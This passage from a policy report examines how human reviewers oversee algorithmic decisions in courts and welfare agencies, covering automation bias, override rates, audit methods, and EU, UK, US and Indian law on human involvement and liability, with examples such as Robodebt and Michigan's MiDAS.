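Albright argues that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for a mistake, because the judge can point to the tool if someone they released commits a crime. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that they faced worse consequences for wrongly releasing someone than for wrongly detaining someone. On this account, whether people follow a machine depends on whether it protects them or conflicts with their aims.

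Judges also have more authority and experience than most people who check software recommendations, and they answer publicly for their decisions. *Computer Says No* (2021) summarises earlier research in which people who felt accountable examined their decisions more thoroughly, which reduced automation bias. A clerk who approves dozens of anonymous drafts a day may not feel accountable in this way.

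Frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias. A judge can reject many correct recommendations because she dislikes the tool's aims and still accept an incorrect one without noticing the mistake. To find out whether reviewers catch errors, researchers need cases in which they know the machine was wrong.

### A software fault that tested reviewers

Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It marks the most serious as "mandatory", which means that staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For some time, the software miscalculated some of the data behind the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had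 seen and the decisions they had made.

Staff investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the software marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that staff had chosen well.

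The 57% is not an error rate, because most wrong scores were close to the right ones and a caller may have described something alarming that the score did not include. Still, the overrides of mistaken flags are impressive because each needed a supervisor's approval. The researchers suggest that staff were able to spot mistakes because they had heard the call, could check the original records, which were still correct, and had learned the job before the county introduced the tool. New staff who have always worked with a score might do worse.

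### Selective adherence

Reviewers may also show what researchers call selective adherence, accepting advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In two experiments, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, however, they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, but a national scandal over discriminatory benefit checks may have made them more careful.

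Findings from real decisions are just as mixed. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high risk scores than with black defendants with the same scores. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff's willingness to follow the tool did not differ by race in a way that would have worsened existing disparities. An agency should compare override rates between groups of claimants, because even software that treats everyone equally can lead to unequal decisions if reviewers correct its mistakes only for some people.

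### From a score to a finished draft

Judges' frequent overrides of risk scores are weak evidence that officials will reject bad machine-drafted decisions. A judge who disagrees with a score imposes the sentence she had in mind, while a benefits referee who disagrees with a draft may have to write a new decision, which takes much longer than signing the draft. The draft also supplies the facts and the reasons, so the referee has less need to form her own view of the case.

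The type of question matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias has mostly used tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing a fault, while distrust of algorithms has mostly appeared in forecasting tasks. Benefit cases can involve questions with knowable answers, such as whether a claimant emailed his employer, which suggests that automation bias may be the greater danger in these cases. However, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies* argues that forecasting can also increase automation bias because it is so difficult.

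One advantage of drafts is that a reviewer can compare them with the file, whereas a risk score of 14 contains nothing a judge could look up. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations could increase over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with working it out. A quotation with a link to the page is easy to check, and the law students in the Los Angeles trial by Worledge and colleagues caught most of the tool's mistakes with such links. It is harder to notice that the software overlooked a document, because no link leads to it.

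Fluent writing may make gaps in a machine's recommendation harder to notice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a language model's output seem more credible, and cites older research in which people under mental load were especially likely to skip their own checks. Nobody seems to have tested this with officials who approve drafts all day.

Better software can also make checking harder, because errors become rarer. If 2% of drafts are wrong and a referee reads 20 a day, she will see a wrong one about every two and a half days. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who evaluated answers with help from an AI that they knew was usually, but not always, right, and concludes that giving them useful support is difficult.

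One remedy is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the machine's answer. Green and *Trusting the Tool* both cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar sequence for US food aid. A caseworker decides the case, a language model then reads the file and flags possible errors, and a reviewer spends five minutes checking each one. This keeps the first decision independent, but the caseworker spends just as long on it. She might also become less careful if she expects the software to catch her mistakes.

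### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make matters worse. Agencies adopt flawed systems that they would not allow to decide alone, because a person has to approve the results. If that person misses the flaws, the public gets the same wrong decisions but has more confidence in them.

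The reviewer may take the blame for the machine's mistake. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief's department had chosen to use a system that he himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

Green also sees a contradiction in adopting software because it is more accurate than an agency's staff and then asking the same staff to find its errors. Requiring more overrides would not help, because people often override correct recommendations and accept incorrect ones. Green argues that if software needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Green would also require agencies to present evidence that their form of review works and obtain public approval before adopting a system.

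This argument is strongest for predictions, where the reviewer cannot know the right answer. It is weaker for a draft that misstates a date, since an ordinary reviewer can correct it even if the software is more accurate on average. Green's demand for evidence applies equally to predictions and drafts.

### Time, evidence, authority and feedback

Green mentions the Allegheny study as an exception to the general finding. The study supports the most common reply, which is that people can oversee software under the right conditions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, so reviewers need enough time. Nevada's estimate of 10 to 30 minutes per draft would be plenty for a short file but barely enough for a long hearing.

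To check a recommendation, reviewers need evidence that doesn't come from the software. Hotline staff in Allegheny County could listen to the caller. Michigan's unemployment staff applied the same rules as MiDAS and had little else to check its results against.

Reviewers have authority if they can reject an output without facing strong resistance. Staff in Allegheny could do this even though they needed a supervisor's approval. A simple way to avoid discouraging overrides is to require equally detailed reasons for accepting and rejecting a recommendation.

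Officials often don't find out whether their decisions were right. An official who approves a wrong refusal may never hear about it, especially if the claimant doesn't appeal or a different office handles the appeal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare experiments in which ordinary people predicted reoffending. Participants who learned after each case whether they had been right did relatively well, and those in studies without immediate feedback did considerably worse.

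These conditions take up staff time, which reduces the savings from automation. An agency that can't spare that time has a reason not to adopt the software, so the reply is fairly close to Green's position.

### What an override rate leaves open

The override rate combines the quality of the software with the quality of the review:

override rate = (share of drafts that are wrong × share of wrong drafts caught) + (share of drafts that are right × share of right drafts changed)

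An agency usually knows only the total. The table shows four hypothetical offices that each review 1,000 drafts. In all four, reviewers correct every wrong draft they catch, and any right draft they change becomes wrong.

| Office | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts made wrong | Override rate | Wrong decisions issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
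| Poor software, careless reviewer | 200 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 184 |
| Poor software, careful reviewer | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20% | 40 |
| Good software, reviewer with poor judgment | 20 | 10 | 190 | 20% | 200 |

The first two offices have the same low override rate, but the second issues 46 times as many wrong decisions. High override rates, as in the third and fourth offices, are no more informative. Review removes most of the errors in the third office, but the fourth would do much better if it issued the drafts without review.

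### Planted errors

An agency can plant errors in drafts to measure how many its reviewers catch. A small team takes real drafts, changes something that matters, and puts them in the normal queue. The team might delete a reference to a claimant's medical certificate or move a date past a deadline. If a reviewer signs an altered draft, the system stops it before it reaches the claimant. Reviewers should know that these tests take place, but not which drafts are tests.

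Dividing the override rate by the share of planted errors that reviewers catch gives an upper limit on the share of the software's drafts that are wrong. If reviewers override 2% of drafts and catch 90% of planted errors, at most about 2.2% of drafts are wrong. If they catch only 9%, the share could be as high as 22%. This holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. Easier errors, such as misspelt names, would make the test overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

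The agency also needs enough planted errors. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If one reviewer catches 8 out of 10, that person's true rate could be from about 49% to 94%, a range too wide to judge them by. Planting many more errors would make reviewers unusually alert, and the test would no longer reflect their normal work.

### Blind second decisions

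Planted errors test only whether reviewers notice the mistakes that someone thought to plant. In a blind second decision, another official decides the same case from the original file without seeing the draft or the first decision. At 30 minutes per case, 200 cases take 100 hours.

Two careful people will sometimes disagree even without software, so the agency should have a third official decide each case blind as well. If the two blind officials disagree in 10% of cases but the approved drafts differ from each of them in 16%, the drafts are probably changing some outcomes. These changes might be improvements, so a senior official has to examine the disputed cases without knowing which decision began as a draft.

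The agency could also withhold the draft in a random sample of cases, as the court trial did with risk scores, and compare the quality of decisions made with and without it. This is the most direct way to find out whether the software helps. Claimants in the sample would still get an ordinary decision by a person.

### Override rates by reviewer and workload

Override rates are more useful when an agency compares them between people who receive similar cases. If it assigns drafts at random and most reviewers change about 8%, someone with 200 drafts should change about 16. Chance alone would very rarely produce only 2 changes, so a reviewer with that few may be careless or may have misunderstood what reviewers are allowed to change. An unusually high rate is also worth checking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on 62 judges in which some who departed from the algorithm did better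 than it, apparently because they used relevant details that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others gave too much weight to details with little predictive value, such as an address in another state.

The same records can show the effect of workload. If drafts arrive in random order, those at the end of the day should contain about as many errors as those at the start. A reviewer who changes 8% of her first 20 drafts each day and 3% of the rest is probably reading the later ones less carefully. Her manager could then set the daily quota at 20 drafts.

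## Legal duties of review and responsibility for errors

Many laws give people a right to human involvement in automated decisions, but few specify how much the human must examine. An official can sign a decision in a second without reading the file, which may take half an hour. One test of these laws is therefore whether they accept a signature alone or require the reviewer to have the power, time and information to decide otherwise. Another is what happens under them when one fault affects thousands of cases, most of which no reviewer or appeal body ever sees.

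### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It permits them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards.

Public agencies mostly rely on Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the article guarantees a right to human intervention and a right to contest the decision. It doesn't guarantee these rights for decisions authorised by law, so each legislature chooses the safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, they should include human intervention, but a preamble is not binding by itself. A state can therefore let software decide benefit claims without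 a caseworker, as Sweden has let its municipalities do since 2022.

A ruling by the EU's top court (CJEU, 2023) made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the software recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The company gave only a broad outline and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. But a German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, and the CJEU ruled that a score with such a determining role is itself a decision under Article 22. The German court had also pointed out that there would be a gap in protection if Article 22 covered only the bank's decision, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have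 to.

The ruling concerned a score that one company sent to another, so it doesn't settle whether a draft used within a single agency also counts as a decision. If such a draft does count, claimants will struggle to prove that it was decisive, because a low override rate is not enough proof on its own. A court would need other evidence, such as how long the official had each file open.

### An explanation that a person can use

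In a later case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a woman whose credit had been scored was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied, so that she could contest the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. A company that considers the information a trade secret must turn to an authority or court, which then weighs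 the competing rights, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

By this standard, the 136,000 lines of rules that Trelleborg released would not be an adequate explanation, but a page in plain Swedish might be. Such an explanation could also have helped the woman in the earlier example see Robodebt's error at once. She would have read that the department assumed she earned $1,000 every fortnight, and that she would owe nothing if she had earned the whole $26,000 before claiming.

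### The AI Act's rules for courts and benefits

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on high-risk AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. They also include systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Systems for purely administrative court tasks, such as anonymising judgments, are not high-risk. If an EU country used Nevada's drafting tool or Shenzhen's court system, the high-risk rules would probably apply.

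Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation of the AI's role in it, even if a person made the decision.

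These rules would not have prevented the worst failures described in this report. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people, so it probably excludes Robodebt's averaging and the German payment-order system. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of personal data whatever the technique.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment entered into force six days earlier, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in courts and benefit agencies. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

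### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. It generally permits automated decisions if the people affected are told about them and can comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records, so an agency has less freedom to automate disability claims than claims that depend only on wages.

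Under the Act, a decision is automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. According to draft guidance from the data protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has training, the relevant data and authority to change the result, and uses them in every case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. An agency that reviews only flagged cases, random samples or objections is therefore making automated decisions in all the cases that nobody examines.

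The guidance rejects approval without real review more clearly than EU law does, but it sets no minimum time per case. A reviewer can hardly consider a 50-page file in one minute, yet an agency with a high daily quota could still claim to meet each criterion. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the regulator has already found a similar problem in recruitment, where many employers described their tools as decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement.

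The draft may also leave a gap for fixed rules. It distinguishes a decision, which involves evaluating personal information, from merely applying a rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An agency could argue that dividing annual wages by 26 is such a rule. Yet the draft treats software that assesses benefit entitlement through profiling as making automated decisions. A benefit calculation by fixed rules falls between these examples, and the final guidance should make clear whether it counts as a decision. That guidance was still forthcoming on 13 November, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

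Ministers can also specify, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. For the intelligence services, the Act requires only that the process include an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision, whether or not anyone uses it.

### Due process in the United States

American law does not give people a general right to have a human decide their case. The Constitution's due process clauses do require the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard when it takes away their property, which can include a benefit they already receive.

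How much of a hearing they get, and when, depends on the Supreme Court's ruling in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after considering a questionnaire he had filled in and reports from his doctors. The court held that he was not entitled to a hearing beforehand, since he could have one later and recover the money if he won. It weighed three things:

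- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how far an additional safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

Michigan's automated fraud findings do badly on this test. The agency demanded $35,475 from Patti Jo Cahoo and later reversed 85% of the findings that the software had made alone. Phoning claimants was an obvious safeguard. A half-hour call would have cost $25 at $50 an hour, and 15% of the reversals in the agency's May 2017 count came after the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new.

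But a balancing test makes it hard for officials to know in advance what is unlawful. The federal appeals court ruled that two Michigan officials were immune from Cahoo's claims partly because no clearly established law had prohibited what they did.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The official has to consider the evidence, although assistants may sift and analyse it first. A program that summarises a file could count as such an assistant, but an official who signs a decision without reading either the file or the summary has not decided the case in this sense. But in 1941 the court ruled in the same dispute that judges should not question officials about how they reached their decisions, which makes it hard for a claimant to prove that nobody read the file.

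### India's draft rules for courts

India's proposed rules for courts are the most detailed. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would prohibit any judicial outcome based solely on AI output. They would also ban the risk scores for bail and reoffending that American courts use. No authority could waive these prohibitions. The consultation closed in July, and in late November the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft.

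Under the draft, officers supervising an AI system would have full discretion to reject its output and would have to take reasonable care to verify it. They could skip verification by recording their reasons in writing, which weakens that duty. Administrative tools would need no case-by-case verification once the court's AI office had certified them as reliable. The draft classifies filing and registration as administrative, although a tenant can lose her case if a program files her answer under the wrong case number.

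Under the draft, courts would have to tell the parties when an AI tool materially assists in a way that may affect their proceedings. This goes further than Los Angeles's disclosure policy, which covers only documents written entirely by AI. But the draft also favours adoption and requires written reasons for refusing to permit a tool. Gujarat's high court has been more cautious. Prasad (2026) reports in *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* that the court's April 2026 policy bars judges from using AI to decide cases or prepare judgments, but allows it for research and administrative work.

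### Power, information and time

The table applies the same test to all five sets of rules.

| Rules | Power to decide otherwise | Information | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not defined; a score followed in almost all cases can itself be the decision | Not defined | None |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Required | Overseers must understand the system and its limits | None |
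| UK Act and draft guidance | Required | Reviewers must consider the relevant data in every case | None |
| US due process | The official must actually decide | The official must consider the evidence, but this is hard to prove | None |
| India's draft rules | Required | Officers must verify the output, unless they record reasons for not doing so | None |

These rules are all meant to require more than a signature, but none sets a minimum review time. A single minimum would make little sense for both a parking fine and a disability claim. A law could instead require agencies to record how long reviewers spend on each type of case and publish the figures alongside the length of the files. If Nevada reported a median review time of four minutes for hearings that lasted five hours, that would be enough to show inadequate review without questioning the referees about their reasoning.

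### Who answers for a wrong decision

The official who signed a decision is the easiest person to hold responsible for its errors. India's draft makes the officer who used the AI solely accountable for the decision and does not accept hallucination or an opaque system as an excuse. Gujarat's policy includes personal liability and disciplinary sanctions, according to the Universidad de los Andes' *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration*. Such rules give officials a good reason to read the file. But officials seldom choose the software or set their own quotas, and a clerk with seven minutes per case can't make up for poor software or an excessive quota.

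The agency head usually controls both, but is harder to hold responsible. Michigan's agency director was immune from the lawsuit. Ministers are even further removed from individual decisions. Australia's anti-corruption commission cleared Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when officials planned Robodebt, of corrupt conduct.

Vendors can argue, as FAST Enterprises did in Michigan, that they built what the state ordered. India's draft would require contracts to address this in advance by dividing liability between the court and the vendor. It would also require vendors to compensate the court for claims arising from defects in their software. That would protect the court's budget, but a litigant would still have to establish her own claim.

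In practice, the public has paid most of the compensation. Caputo argues that people can only hold the government to account if they can identify the official or institution responsible for an action. Contracts and approval records could assign that responsibility according to what each party controls. The official would be responsible for mistakes visible in the file, the agency head for staffing and quotas, the vendor for software that departs from its specification, and the minister for the scheme's legal basis. Under this division, a caseworker would not have been responsible for Robodebt's averaging rule, because the rule was wrong before any file reached her.

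### Why individual appeals miss a shared fault

In Michigan, judges upheld the computer's fraud findings in just 8% of appeals, but only about 5,000 cases were appealed and nearly 63,000 were not. If the 8% rate holds for all 5,000, appeals corrected about 4,600 wrong findings. The agency's own review later corrected another 43,928, so individual appeals corrected roughly one wrong finding in ten.

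More appeals would also have required judges to spend a lot of time finding the same few faults. At four hours per case for the hearing and written decision, 43,928 appeals would take about 176,000 hours, a year's work for 110 full-time judges.

An appeal body also hears one case at a time. A judge who finds that the agency averaged one man's wages has no list of the other people affected, and usually no power to order the agency to correct their cases. Agencies can avoid a general ruling by conceding to anyone who threatens to obtain one, as Australian officials tried to do in Masterton's case.

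Class actions can combine such cases, but they are slow and uncertain. The Michigan court refused to let Cahoo and the others sue on behalf of everyone affected. Rights to an explanation or to human intervention have the same weakness as appeals, because each person has to suspect a mistake and act on it.

### The dispute over a right to a human decision

Supporters of a right to a human decision argue that a person can recognise circumstances that rule-makers did not foresee, which was Inger Grahn's objection in Kungsbacka. A person can also hear someone out and hesitate. Before MiDAS, Michigan's staff were reluctant to accuse claimants of fraud. The consultants treated this reluctance as a defect, but it protected people whom the software later accused within seconds.

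In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers several justifications for such a right, including accuracy and a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons. He concludes that none of them supports a general right, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the people given an 80% chance of repaying a loan actually repay it.

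There is good evidence that human decisions are often worse than supporters of this right assume. In the Los Angeles audit, the court's attorneys and judges stopped none of the six requests with major defects, and judges in Virginia were more lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high risk scores. A hundred judges who each make different mistakes are also very difficult to correct, whereas if a program misreads a date, a court can order one repair that fixes every future case. On this view, the uniformity that Kralik objected to in Los Angeles is partly an advantage, because it makes errors consistent enough to find.

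The same property let Robodebt's single averaging rule produce hundreds of thousands of debts. A central repair helps only if someone detects the fault and has the power to order the repair. Robodebt continued for years after tribunal members had identified the problem. Calibration wouldn't have helped either, because the software applied an unlawful rule and made no predictions.

Human review is most justified where a decision depends on something the data can't establish, such as whether a claimant meant to deceive. Michigan now rightly requires human verification of fraud findings. Review is less justified for calculating a court fee or checking a deadline, where a reviewer adds little and the time is better spent on contested files.

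### Audits, registers and samples

Caputo proposes reviewing American agencies' AI systems as well as their individual decisions. An agency would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update amounted to amending the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal procedure. Courts would give weight to an agency's use of AI if the agency had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Because one evaluation can serve many decisions, the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases.

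This approach suits factual errors, such as wages that the software assigns to the wrong person, better than errors of law. An audit of accuracy could have confirmed that Robodebt's software correctly divided annual income by 26 without detecting that it was unlawful to base debts on that average. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of the law, so an American court would have to decide independently whether such a rule was lawful. Even if a system decides 98% of cases correctly, the other 2% still need a remedy.

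The choice of auditor also matters. India's draft requires courts to conduct an in-house audit at least once a year and forbids them to share source code or data with outside auditors. That protects confidential files, but the court would be checking a tool it had chosen itself. In Los Angeles, outside researchers found the defects that the court's own review had missed.

Public registers can help outsiders notice that separate complaints have the same cause. India's courts would record each system's purpose, vendor, audits and incidents, though they could withhold parts of this from the public. The AI Act will require public authorities to register their high-risk systems in an EU database. A register would have alerted welfare lawyers to the problem with Robodebt if it had stated that the department spread annual earnings evenly across the year, but a list of names and suppliers would have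 revealed little.

Sampling finds faults that nobody suspects, if the sample is large enough. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year and staff re-examine 200 at random. They will almost certainly find a fault that affects 5% of cases. A fault that affects one case in a thousand harms 1,000 people a year, but the sample has an 82% chance of including none of their cases. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, staff would have to re-examine about 3,000 cases. At half an hour each, that is a little less than one full-time post, a small cost for an agency of that size.

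### Reopening every affected case

Once an agency has found a faulty rule, it can search its records for every decision the rule affected. It can then stop collecting money under those decisions, recalculate each case and send refunds without waiting for applications. Michigan and Australia both did much of this, but only under pressure from lawsuits and years after the first warnings.

A law could make reopening automatic. In 2024, the UK Parliament passed such a law for Post Office branch managers convicted based on evidence from faulty accounting software called Horizon. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act quashed the convictions that met its criteria, so the managers did not each have to appeal. India's draft is weaker because a litigant harmed by a prohibited use of AI would still have to apply to the court, although staff would have to immediately report faults that could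 have legal consequences, and high courts would share what they learned.

The main objection to reopening decided cases is that decisions have to become final at some point. A creditor who has collected a debt under a court order needs to know that the money is his, and reopening thousands of such cases would affect people who did nothing wrong. The objection is much weaker when the state holds the money. An agency would also find errors in claimants' favour, and reclaiming those sums years later could cause new hardship. A law could therefore limit automatic reopening to errors that harmed the claimant.

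To reopen cases, staff also need records of which software version decided each one and what data it used. Otherwise they can't tell whom the fault affected. Appeal deadlines are another obstacle. In 2024, Michigan was still collecting from people who had missed the 30-day limit, and a duty to reopen would help them only if it overrode that limit.
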